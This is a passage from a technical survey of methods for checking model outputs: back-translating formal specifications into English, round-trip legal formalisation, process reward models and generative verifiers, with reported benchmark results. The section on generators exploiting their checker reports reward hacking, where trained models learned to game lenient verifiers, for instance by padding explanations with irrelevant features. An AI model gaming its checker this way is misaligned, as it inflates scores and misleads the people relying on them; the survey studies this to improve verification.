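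2. A *judge* receives the request and the description, but not the formal statement. It decides whether the two express the same guarantee and names any discrepancy.

One of their examples is in Dafny, a programming language in which every method can carry a contract. The request is to remove the front element of an array a and return the result as c. The contract reads:

```
requires a.Length > 0
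ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

The first line is a condition on the input, and the second must hold when the program finishes. Dafny counts positions from 0, and a range includes its first position but excludes its last. If a contains 7, 8 and 9, the contract requires c to contain 7 and 8, which drops the last element instead of the first. The correct range, a[1..], would give 8 and 9. The verifier would report success for a program that drops the last element.

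Claude Haiku 4.5, as describer, wrote that c contains "all elements except the last one". Claude Sonnet 4.6, as judge, compared this with the request to remove the front element and rejected the contract. The mistake was one wrong index in the code, which appeared in the English description as "last" instead of "first".

### The test on 3,234 pairs

Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs of a request and a formal statement. In 362 pairs, the statement is a Dafny contract for a textbook program. The rest are competition problems in three proof languages: 1,296 in Lean, 920 in Isabelle and 656 in Rocq. In 1,380 pairs, the request and the statement disagree because someone altered one of them, for example by negating the statement, replacing "for all" with "there exists" or changing a constant. All 182 defective Dafny programs still pass the verifier.

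A checker could do well on such a collection just by noticing which statements looked edited. To prevent this, 1,029 of the 1,854 matching pairs contain edits that proofs or general laws of logic confirm keep the meaning, such as a double negation or an added condition that is always true. In an early version of the test, claimcheck's prompts included the name of each pair, which recorded how the pair was made. Amster and colleagues removed this clue before producing the results below.

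The evaluation compared the balanced accuracy of claimcheck with that of two kinds of single call, both using the same judge model. The plain call showed the model the request and the formal statement and asked for a yes or no. The hinted call added the list of harmless edits and common mismatches that claimcheck's judge also receives.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
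| Plain single call | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| Hinted single call | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| claimcheck | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

Claimcheck scored 8.2 to 9.8 points higher than the plain call and 4.2 to 6.0 points higher than the hinted one, mostly because it rejected fewer matching pairs. Depending on the language, claimcheck accepted 77.8% to 91.7% of the matching pairs, and the hinted call accepted 66.5% to 85.6%.

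On Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4% of the real defects and the hinted call caught 95.9%. Of the 665 defective statements, claimcheck passed about 77 and the hinted call about 27. Of the 631 good ones, claimcheck wrongly rejected about 80 and the hinted call about 186. Claimcheck has the higher balanced accuracy, but someone who wants to rely on accepted statements might prefer the hinted call. The published rates imply that acceptance by the hinted call multiplies the odds that a Lean statement is right by about 17, while acceptance by claimcheck multiplies them by about 7.5. On Dafny, the factors are about 11 for the hinted call and 17 for claimcheck.

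The results for Isabelle and Rocq are less informative about subtle errors because 92% and 83% of the defects, respectively, are negated statements. These are the easiest to catch, since they mean the opposite of the request. Every item is also a single contract or theorem, short enough to describe in a few sentences.

### What happens when a part is changed

Amster and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time to see which parts mattered.

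| Change | Effect on balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Skip the description | 2.8 to 6.0 points lower |
| Show the describer the request | 0.8 to 3.0 points lower |
| Show the judge the formal statement as well | 1.4 to 4.5 points lower |
| Remove some harmless edits from the hints | at most 0.8 points of change |

Without a description, the judge has to see the formal statement, so the first row's baseline is the version in the third row. The method was less accurate without the description than the hinted single call on all four languages, so the gain doesn't come from the judge's prompt or answer format.

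Showing the describer the request reduced the share of defects caught by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, while the acceptance of good statements stayed the same or rose. A describer that knows the request may tend to repeat it, which would explain the drop. Showing the judge more information also made results worse, which is harder to explain. On the three proof languages, the judge accepted 9.9 to 12.0 percentage points fewer of the good statements, perhaps because it treated unfamiliar notation as a mismatch. The last row checks whether the hints worked as an answer key for the harmless edits. Removing some of these edits from the hints made almost no difference.

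The choice of judge mattered more than any of these changes. Amster and colleagues tried three other judges in the version where the judge sees both the description and the formal statement. GPT-5.6 Luna gained 18.6 to 25.2 points over a plain call, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with its reasoning switched off, gained 6.2 to 27.5. But Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91.4% to 94.8% with a plain call, and adding the description left it within a point of its hinted call. Gemini's hinted call also beat the full claimcheck method with Sonnet on all four languages, so a user who can choose the judge would do better to change it than to add a describer. They did not test Gemini as a judge that sees only the description, which worked better for Sonnet.

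The collection also can't show whether a describer repeats the errors of the model it checks, because its defects came from rules that altered existing statements and requests, not from a model that misunderstood a request. When Gemini served as both describer and judge, the score changed by at most 1.1 points, but it was still reading statements written by other people. A model that misreads notation when writing a specification may misread it the same way when describing that specification.

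### Studies in which description did not help

Mathesis compared direct judging with a similar description method and found the opposite. Yu and colleagues used statements that models had written for problems from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, and people labelled each one as faithful or not. DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, did all the describing and judging.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
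|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Description compared with the request | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

Precision is the share of positive verdicts that are right, recall is the share of positive cases found, and F1 is their harmonic mean. LeanScorer, the team's own method, splits the problem into its assumptions and conclusions, rates how well the formal statement expresses each one, and rejects the statement if any has a major mismatch.

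The paper is inconsistent about what counts as a positive. In one passage, positives are mismatches, which would mean that the description method missed half of them. In another, they are faithful statements. In that case, the method rejected half of the faithful statements, but 93% of the statements it accepted were faithful, compared with 73% for direct judging. A cautious user might prefer the description method for that reason.

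Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, found almost no difference between comparing a description of the output with the request and judging the output directly. They scored candidate assertions about what must hold after a Java method runs. The plain comparison had an AUROC of 0.610, and direct judging 0.622. Their own technique, Monty, matches the clauses of the description and the request in both directions and also gives the judge the Java method's documentation and signature. It reached 0.659, still closer to random scoring (0.5) than to a perfect ranking (1).

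The choice of measure could explain part of the disagreement. Unlike balanced accuracy, F1 doesn't count negative cases that a checker classifies correctly. With Mathesis's precision and recall, if 50 of 100 statements were positive, direct judging would have a balanced accuracy of 81.5% and the description method 73.1%. If 65 were positive, the description method would score higher, at 71.5% against 65.7%. If 73 were positive, a checker that called every statement positive would match direct judging's precision and recall.

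The judge's strength does not explain the conflict. In Amster and colleagues' test, descriptions helped weaker judges the most, so an older model such as DeepSeek-V3 should have benefited.

The harmless edits in the claimcheck collection favour description, because the describer had instructions to ignore structure that carries no meaning. But claimcheck also accepted more of the unedited good statements than the hinted call did (78.4% to 95.2%, depending on the language, against 69.7% to 91.9%), so the edits explain only part of its advantage.

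The judge may also be comparing the texts too strictly. An early version of claimcheck instructed the judge to flag a mismatch when in doubt, while the tested version instructs it only to decide whether the two texts express the same guarantee. A strict judge may reject a good statement because its description uses different words, and Liu and colleagues report that models were too sensitive to phrasing when asked whether two texts were equivalent. This would be consistent with Mathesis's low recall if the positives were faithful statements. However, when Liu and colleagues replaced an equivalence test with clause matching, the AUROC rose only from 0.608 to 0.618. Most of their improvement came from the information about the code.

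The studies also tested different kinds of error. Most defects in the claimcheck collection came from rules, while those in Mathesis came from models, which may have more trouble recognising their own kind of error in a description. To settle the question, researchers could run both methods on the same model-written statements with the same hints and report false accepts and false rejects separately.

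### A full round trip through Texas law

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, replace the judge's comparison of two English texts with a logical test. The procedure has four steps:

1. A model translates a legal rule into a logical formula.
2. A model that has not seen the rule translates the formula back into English.
3. A model translates this English text into a second formula.
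4. A solver, a program that searches for cases satisfying logical conditions, looks for a situation in which the two formulas give different results. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent.

Both formulas must use the same fixed vocabulary so that the solver can compare them. The vocabulary contains nearly 200 terms, such as one for a vehicle's speed at a given time. The team tested 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

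When the formulas differ, a model compares each version with the next and identifies the first translation that changed the meaning. The system repairs that translation, redoes the later ones and tests again, up to three times. The table shows the share of rules that passed.

| Rules and model | No repair | Redo everything | Repair the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
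| Traffic, GPT | 61.3% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife, GPT | 67.1% | 85.5% | 78.9% |

Targeted repair worked less well for GPT because it attributed the fault to the first translation in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules. The team had told it to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault. When they told it to consider all the steps together, those shares fell to 9% and 16%. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT did everything else, the final pass rates rose to 90.7% and 94.7%. In two repeat runs, Claude's small lead over redoing everything disappeared for the wildlife rules.

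A higher pass rate doesn't by itself mean that more formulas are right, since the system keeps making repairs until the formulas agree. To measure this separately, Amrollahi and colleagues used a small classifier to compare each original rule with the English text from step 2, and counted a pair as *drift* if the texts contradicted each other or seemed unrelated. After repair, rules that failed the solver's test drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed. Some of these ratios rest on very few cases. For traffic rules with Claude, 3 of the 22 failing rules and 12 of the 128 passing rules drifted. Before any repair, 24.1% of failing rules and 15.1% of passing rules drifted across all four combinations.

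Drift is also not fully independent of the solver's test, because both depend on the English text from step 2. A poor translation there can cause drift and a failed test even if the first formula was right. In a small check, one of the researchers judged 25 formulas without knowing which had passed the test. One of the 14 that had passed had a minor fault, as did 3 of the 11 that had failed. The other eight failures were false alarms.

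The two formulas can agree and both be wrong. Suppose a rule requires drivers to stop for a school bus unless a barrier separates the two roadways, and the first formula leaves out the exception. An accurate description of that formula also leaves it out, and so does the second formula, which a model writes from the description. The solver finds the formulas equivalent, and the rule passes. If the second and third translations are accurate, the rule passes whatever mistake the first contains, because the solver never compares anything with the original rule. The test can still give a useful warning, since a rule that is hard to translate once is probably hard to translate again. But comparing the description with the rule, as claimcheck's judge does, would catch the missing exception directly.

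### Earlier uses of the idea

Describing formal statements in English is an attractive check partly because models do this better than they write formal statements. Yuhuai Wu and colleagues found in 2022 that Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, translated Isabelle into English far more reliably than English into Isabelle. *FMC* (2025) relies on the same difference to filter a collection of formal competition problems. A model translates each formal statement back into English, and comparing the translation with the original problem exposes unfaithful statements.

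Clover, which Sun and colleagues published in 2024, checks whether a program, its formal annotations and its English description match. In one of its tests, a model writes a new description from the annotations alone, and GPT-4 compares it with the original. Amster and colleagues, who took their Dafny programs from Clover's collection, report that this test accepted all 60 correct programs and rejected 40% to 70% of each kind of incorrect program in a single attempt. Clover did not compare the test with a model that judges the match directly.

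Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin proposed round-trip correctness for code in 2024. A model describes a working program and then writes a new one from the description, and a test suite checks whether the new program behaves like the original. This measures how well the model handles code without anyone writing reference descriptions, but it detects only the differences that the tests cover.

For a question with a short answer, a model can also try to rebuild the question from the solution. In the lawn-mowing problem, a question rebuilt from the wrong solution would probably have the girl earning $4 every time, and comparing it with the original would reveal the missing condition. But if the model copies the condition into its solution and then doesn't use it, the rebuilt question may include it, and the comparison would not reveal the mistake.

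### Errors that disappear on the way back

People who can't read a language have long checked translations into it by translating them back. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020) says this practice fell out of favour after studies in 2005 and 2006 found that the score of a round trip revealed little about the quality of the forward translation. Those studies measured quality by word overlap, but a 2010 study that used human ratings found a positive correlation between the two.

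Translating a bad translation back can reproduce the original text exactly if the errors cancel out. The 2005 study by Somers found this with the idiom "tit for tat". A system that translates an idiom word for word can produce nonsense in the other language, then restore the original by translating that nonsense back word for word. Describing formal statements back has the same weakness. If one model writes "at least 5" where the request said "more than 5", and the describer then reports "more than 5", the description matches the request and the error goes undetected.

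The describer may also repair an error without making a matching mistake in the other direction. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) planted 5,332 errors in translated farm machinery manuals in 24 languages, for example by changing "must" to "should" or removing a "not". A small model, EuroLLM-1.7B, translated the altered text back into English, first as released and then after further training on other manuals from the same manufacturer. Oksanen also trained the same model to read the English and the translation together and report differences.

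| Share of planted errors detected | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation, all errors | 81% | 65% |
| Back-translation, weakened obligations | 94% | 30% |
| Direct comparison, all errors | 19% | 91% |

In one case, an altered Estonian text had "should" in an instruction about collecting used oil, and the trained model translated it back as "must". The model had never seen the English original of that manual, but it had learned the usual wording of such instructions from the other manuals. Hiding the request therefore doesn't guarantee an independent description. Standard translation quality scores rose during the same training, so they didn't reveal the problem.

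The direct checker detected only 62% of changed units and never flagged a change from "Nm", a unit of torque, to "N". When Oksanen examined 20 of its alerts on real Finnish translations, 19 were false.

Larger models that follow instructions may repair less. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tested models on sentences designed to expose the classic failures of round trips. Stronger models often kept an awkward intermediate translation awkward, because their instructions were to translate faithfully. The models also ranked in a similar order to their order on ordinary sentences. That supports using round trips to compare models, but Oksanen cites earlier work in which scores agreed well with human ratings of whole systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences. Someone checking one specification needs scores that are reliable for individual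 texts.

A description can also leave out the detail that makes an output wrong. One of Liu and colleagues' examples is a Java method that inserts an element into a list. A candidate assertion fails with an error if the inserted element is null, Java's marker for a missing value. The description says only that the element at the chosen position "equals the inserted element", which matches the request, so the judge gave the assertion a perfect score. Another candidate also got a perfect score, although an extra bracket made it invalid. Running the assertions exposed both faults.

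Even a perfect description of the output won't reveal a mistake that was already in the request. Clover's collection includes 60 examples in which the English description and the contract had been weakened in the same way. Amster and colleagues left these out of their test because the description and contract often still agree, although both fall short of what the program should do. In the farm manuals, a dangerous instruction in the English original would likewise pass every comparison if it was translated accurately.

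Finding such errors requires someone who knows what the request was meant to achieve. That person may find a concrete case easier to judge than a description. When two plausible assertions remain, Monty looks for an input on which they differ, such as inserting null into the list, and asks the user what should happen. Liu and colleagues simulated the user with an answer key. In their main test of 416 tasks, with gpt-oss as the underlying model, asking the user could help in only nine cases, and it led to the right assertion in all of them.

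## Process reward models: scoring each step

A process reward model (PRM) estimates the probability that each step of a solution is right. This can show where the solution seems to go wrong, unlike a vote on final answers or a description of the whole output. A PRM is a language model trained on solutions with marked steps, whereas an outcome reward model is trained on solutions marked only as right or wrong overall.

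### From step scores to a ranking

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their generator to write each step on its own line so that software could split the solutions into steps. The PRM processes the problem and solution in one pass. After the last token of each step, it outputs a probability that the step is correct, taking into account everything before it.

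Training brings these probabilities closer to the labels. If y is 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one, and the model gives the probability q, the step adds

−[y · ln q + (1 − y) · ln(1 − q)]

to the total that training tries to reduce. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 if the step is right and 2.30 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes cost the most.

To rank whole solutions, a system has to turn the step scores into one number. It can take their minimum, their product or the score of the last step, and these rules can rank the same solutions differently.

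| | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Step scores | 0.90 for each of six steps | 0.98, 0.70, 0.98 |
| Minimum | **0.90** | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.53 | **0.67** |
| Last step | 0.90 | **0.98** |

The minimum favours A because B has a doubtful second step, while the product favours B because A has six steps, any of which could be wrong. If each score is the probability that a step is right given that all the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is right. But the product penalises long solutions heavily, since twenty steps at 0.98 also give 0.67. The minimum has no built-in penalty for length, but a single mistaken low score can get a good solution rejected. The last step's score is useful only if it reflects earlier errors.

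The rule for combining step scores has little effect on average accuracy but more on which solution the system returns. When Lightman and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions to each problem, the chosen solution was right 78.2% of the time using the product of the step scores and 77.6% using the minimum. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared the product with the geometric mean, which corrects the product for length, on the same solutions and step scores. With a PRM from the Qwen family and 32 solutions per problem, the two rules chose different solutions to 216 of the 500 MATH-500 problems but got 372 and 369 answers right.

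Zheng also deleted a step from one solution and scored it again. For all seven scoring models, on both GSM8K and MATH-500, this changed the selected solution more often under the product than under the geometric mean. The difference averaged 9.6 percentage points, but was only one or two points for the Qwen PRM. Deleting a step removes a factor below one from the product, so a solution can score higher after losing part of its argument.

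### Labels from people

With their paper, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, the largest set of human labels in this early work. It has about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They knew the right final answer but had no reference solution to compare with. In nearly all of the data, they stopped labelling a solution at the first negative step.

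The team kept retraining its PRM and sent labellers the wrong-answer solutions that the latest version scored highest, because each of these had to contain at least one step that the PRM had scored wrongly. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful as choosing at random.

Stopping at the first error saves labour, but it leaves no labels for solutions that recover. Current reasoning models often notice a mistake and correct it, as Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. Their PRM estimates two probabilities for each step: α, that the step breaks a sound argument, and β, that it repairs a broken one. If p is the probability that the argument was sound before the step, the probability afterwards is

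p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β.

If p is 0.95 and the next step has α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, p falls to 0.20. If the following step corrects the mistake, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.9, p rises to 0.91. Taking the minimum would still reject this solution because of a mistake that a later step corrected. Gan and colleagues report average improvements of 5.6% over a Qwen PRM when the scores guided a search for solutions and 2.1% when they served as rewards in training.

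### Labels from continuations

Human labels are expensive, so Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an automatic procedure for problems whose answer is known:

1. Cut a solution off after the step to be labelled.
2. Have a model, the *completer*, write N continuations from that point.
3. Count how many reach the right answer.
4. Label the step with that share (a soft label), or with 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none does (a hard label).

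Shao and colleagues used eight continuations and hard labels to mark about 440,000 solutions.

This procedure measures whether the completer can still reach the answer from a given point, not whether the step is true. Suppose a problem asks how many eggs there are in 12 boxes of 6, and a solution begins "12 × 6 = 62". If three of the eight continuations redo the multiplication and get 72, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1, although the step is false. The opposite mistake occurs on hard problems when a sound first step gets a 0 because the completer is not good enough to finish.

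Drawing more continuations can make hard labels worse. If each continuation from a false step has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, the step is labelled 1 in 34% of cases with four continuations and in 57% with eight. When Shao and colleagues compared the labels with their own marks on 160 steps, hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more, while soft labels kept getting closer to the human marks. PRMs trained on the two kinds of label chose solutions about equally well.

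In January 2025, the Qwen team at Alibaba reported in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that PRMs trained on continuation labels were worse at finding wrong steps than those trained on human labels or a language model's judgements. The team attributed this to noise in the labels, since a completer can reach a right answer through wrong steps. *SCAN* (2025) also describes these labels as considerably noisy. The Qwen team then labelled 860,000 solutions using both continuations and a model judge, and kept only the roughly 40% where the two methods agreed on the location of the error. A PRM trained on these solutions did much better than one trained on continuation labels alone, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The team tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the earliest wrong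 step.

The three PRMs performed almost equally well when the Qwen team instead used them to choose the best of several solutions. That test scores only the final answer, so it doesn't penalise a PRM for accepting false steps that lead to a right answer. This may also explain why Shao and colleagues, who tested their PRM the same way, found that their labels worked better than PRM800K. Their training set was also four times as large, and its solutions were more similar to their generators' solutions than PRM800K's were, which came from GPT-4.

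### Labels from a model's judgement

A language model can also label the steps directly. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had Qwen3-32B check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. On 788 steps that the researchers had labelled themselves, the majority vote matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check.

They then trained a smaller PRM on each kind of label. Each PRM's ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on correct and incorrect solutions.

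| How the judge labelled the steps | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 |
| One check, with the right answer shown | 66.4 |
| Vote over 16 checks, without the answer | 67.5 |

Giving the judge the answer helped less than repeating the check. Rahman and colleagues explain that the judge gave too much weight to the answer, accepting flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and rejecting sound steps in those that did not. Continuation labels have a similar weakness. Voting doesn't remove mistakes that the judge makes every time, and the PRM learns them.

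### Step scores, outcome scores and votes in 2023

Lightman and colleagues used PRM800K for the experiment that made PRMs widely known. They fine-tuned the generator, a PRM and an outcome reward model from GPT-4, then sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems held back from the MATH collection, which became the MATH-500 test set. The PRM, the outcome model and voting each chose one answer per problem. The PRM chose correctly 78.2% of the time, much more often than the outcome model, which did slightly better than voting. The PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions increased.

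They also tested the methods on recent exam questions that the models could not have seen in training, with 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | Outcome reward model | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC mathematics contests | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
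| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The outcome model beat voting overall only because of the contest problems, where the generator's most common answer was usually wrong. Voting did better on the three school subjects. The PRM beat both methods on every exam.

A scorer's advantage over voting is clearest when right answers are rare. For one trigonometry problem, only 0.1% of the generator's solutions were right, or about two in 1,860. An answer this rare has almost no chance of winning a vote, but the PRM gave one of these solutions its highest score.

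The main comparison was not quite fair, because the PRM and the outcome model were trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Step labels still worked better at every size of training set. Labels for whole solutions worked better when they came from the large PRM than from checking final answers, because the PRM could reject solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. The researchers think step labels help mainly by showing where the error is. On hard problems, almost every solution contains an error, so marking a whole solution wrong adds little information.

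In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had found no such advantage on school arithmetic. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of data, because in their results training on a few step labels worked about as well as training on many outcome labels.

### Using step scores to weight a vote

A system can combine a PRM with voting by adding up the scores of all solutions that give the same answer, then returning the answer with the highest total. Suppose three solutions end in 18, with scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, and one ends in 26, with a score of 0.9. Taking the highest-scoring solution gives 26, but the weighted vote gives 18, by 1.1 to 0.9. If the three scores were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted vote would also give 26.

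The table compares the methods in three studies. The DeepSeek results are from Shao and colleagues in 2023, and the others are from 2026.

| Generator and test | Solutions per question | Plain vote | PRM alone | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-67B, GSM8K | 256 | 88.2% | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-67B, MATH-500 | 256 | 45.4% | 47.0% | 48.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical exam | 64 | 75.1% | 73.1% | 76.1% |
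| Meerkat-8B, medical exam | 64 | 75.8% | 70.1% | 76.0% |
| UltraMedical-8B, medical exam | 64 | 78.0% | 78.8% | 79.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, seven logic tests | 8 | 54.0% | 61.5% | not tested |

The medical results come from *MedPRMBench*, in which Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM on clinical reasoning and scored each solution by its lowest step score. They also used a second medical exam, giving six combinations of generator and exam. Weighting improved on the plain vote in all six, by 0.24 to 1.10 percentage points, but only the largest gain remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The PRM alone did worse than voting in five of the six.

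This PRM was good at finding errors of the kind it had learned. It detected 75.7% of wrong steps in the study's own test solutions and raised a false alarm on only 2.0% of the sound solutions. However, the researchers had created those errors by altering sound reasoning, and the generators' own mistakes may look different. Choosing one solution out of 64 by its score is also demanding, because a single wrong solution with a very high score is enough to spoil the result. In a weighted vote, that solution would have to outweigh all the solutions that agree on the right answer.

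Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, found a much larger gain for Qwen-2.5-7B on logic problems. Their PRM beat an eight-sample vote on six of seven tests. Voting was right only 54.0% of the time, but at least one of the eight solutions was right 80.0% of the time, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Much of the gain did not depend on the new training data, because an existing version of Qwen adapted to mathematics scored 61.0% when used in place of their PRM.

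The paper's results for Llama-3.1-8B are less reliable. It gives averages of 59.1% for the PRM and 57.4% for voting, but the seven voting scores it lists average 60.9%, which would put voting ahead. On one test, the voting score is also higher than the share of problems for which at least one of the eight solutions is right, which is impossible.

No study has varied one condition at a time to find out when a PRM should replace a vote, but the results fit a simple pattern. A PRM alone does well when its training closely matches the task and the most common answer is often wrong. When the vote is already fairly accurate and the PRM is a weak judge of complete solutions, it is safer to use the PRM's scores to weight the votes. Adding votes to a very good PRM can make results worse, as Shao and colleagues found on GSM8K. All the generators in these studies are small or old by current standards,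 so the size of the gains may not carry over to the strongest models.

### When a generator exploits its checker

Choosing from more solutions gives the PRM more chances to make a serious mistake. If 1% of wrong solutions get a near-perfect score, ten wrong solutions have about a 10% chance of including at least one of these, and 256 have about a 92% chance. Shao and colleagues found that accuracy fell with more solutions when the PRM had 7 billion parameters, but kept rising when it had 70 billion. A small PRM also did worse than plain voting when it scored a larger generator's solutions.

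Training a generator on a PRM's scores puts more pressure on the PRM than using the scores to select answers, because the generator changes in response to them. When Shao and colleagues used their PRM's scores as rewards, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. These gains were larger than those from an outcome reward model, but the PRM was less useful as a checker afterwards. On MATH-500, choosing answers by PRM score beat voting by 2.2 points before training and trailed it by 1.2 points after. Shao and colleagues suggest that the PRM was too weak for the improved generator. Training may also have removed the errors that the PRM could detect and left those it missed.

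Rahman and colleagues had some success with PRM rewards too. They trained a generator on the verdicts of a PRM that wrote out its reasons, and it averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for one trained by checking final answers. When the PRM gave only step labels and a verdict, the average was 44.1%, practically no improvement over checking final answers. They also had to deal with generators that learned to exploit the PRM.

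Exploitation is hard to measure in such experiments because nobody knows the true quality of every step. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task where a program can calculate the true quality. A set of rules allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. The features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for the program to work out exactly which ones each decision depends on. A model has to explain a decision by citing the features responsible, and its true score is high if it cites those features and no others.

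The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against the exact checker and against several faulty ones, and recorded the true score throughout. The true score was 0.731 before this training.

| What the checker rewarded | Checker's score after training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The right features and no others (exact) | same as true score | 0.871 |
| Enough features to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
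| All the right features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| The right decision, whatever the reasons | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The checkers in the second and third rows are too lenient because neither deducts marks for irrelevant features. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three settled the decision, and the checkers' scores rose while the explanations got worse. The last checker gave nearly every answer full marks because nearly all of them already had the right decision, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

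Checkers that erred towards rejection, such as one that randomly misread which features an explanation cited, weakened learning but gave the model nothing to exploit. At the same rate of ranking errors, checkers that erred towards acceptance did about 2.3 times as much damage. Faulty checkers that still ranked explanations in nearly the right order did no harm.

The experiment was small, with 150 training steps, 96 test cases and a single type of task. The checker that rewarded sufficient features did damage in all ten repeat runs with other models and settings, and in seven of them the damage was clearly larger than chance. The size of the damage varied too much to predict. The exact checker also scored the reasons given for a decision, not the successive steps of a solution, so the result applies to PRMs only by analogy. Arunkumar and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Mitsuhashi and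 colleagues, in which random false rejects did more harm than random false accepts on GSM8K. False accepts may have done less harm there because a generator can't learn to trigger errors that occur at random.

### Errors that step scores miss

A PRM scores the steps that are present, so missing steps are hard to detect. After training on the medical data, the PRM of Zheng and colleagues caught 97.5% of steps with a wrong number but only 53.4% of the errors caused by leaving out a necessary step. It caught 68.8% of the errors caused by leaving out a safety check, such as asking about an allergy. Including examples of these omissions in the training data raised detection by 7 points for necessary steps and 20 for safety checks, but also slightly increased false alarms.

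A PRM can also miss an early mistake when the later steps follow from it. In one problem from Lightman and colleagues, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice puts a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob puts a random ball into hers, and the question is how likely the two bags are to match again. The PRM gave a high score to a solution that counts 30 possible exchanges but only five that restore the bags, one per colour. There are actually ten, because Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him. The remaining steps correctly simplify five out of 30 to 1/6, but the answer is 1/3.

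Chi and Wang built such solutions deliberately, by inserting one logical error and recalculating all the later steps from it. They tested general language models, not PRMs, on finding the error in 100 of these solutions. Gemini 3.1 judged 94.1% of the steps correctly but identified the first error in only 82.5% of the solutions. For GPT-5, the figures were 86.6% and 57.5%. The rule for combining scores also matters here, because a PRM may give the wrong step a low score and the consistent steps after it high ones. Using the minimum as the solution's score would then reveal the error, but using the last step's score would hide it.

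A PRM can miss wrong steps when it lacks knowledge of the field. Zheng and colleagues found that the best mathematics PRM they tested caught only 31.7% of the wrong steps in clinical reasoning. Their medical PRM transferred better to mathematics, catching 53.1% of the errors in ProcessBench. But of three versions of the medical PRM, the one built on Llama instead of Qwen scored highest on the medical test and by far the lowest on mathematics. A good score in the field where a PRM was trained therefore doesn't show how well it will do elsewhere.

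Correct but irrelevant steps can pass simply because the labels often allow them. Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive when they scored solutions, so a true statement that led nowhere barely lowered a solution's score. General language models also have trouble with irrelevant steps, even without such labels. Zheng and colleagues prompted several to act as checkers, and among 14 types of clinical error, the strongest models had the most trouble with redundant steps. Their own PRM, trained on examples that marked redundant steps as errors, did about as well on solutions containing such steps as on the rest.

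## Language models that write out their checks

A generative verifier writes an assessment before its verdict, unlike a process reward model, which gives scores without reasons. While writing, the verifier can redo a calculation, test a claim on an example or look for a case the author left out. A person can then read its objections and check whether they are correct. Most recent studies test these verifiers on mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to count or compare.

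### From a written assessment to a verdict

The checker receives the question, the output and instructions for judging it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tell their verifier to give a proof one of three scores: 1 if every step is correct and clearly justified, 0.5 if the argument is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a serious gap. A proof that relies on a result from a paper can't score 1 unless it also proves that result. The verifier has to discuss the key steps and any step that seemed doubtful, then finish with a fixed phrase and a boxed score, a format ordinary software can read. Other verifiers answer yes or no for every step, or identify the first wrong one.

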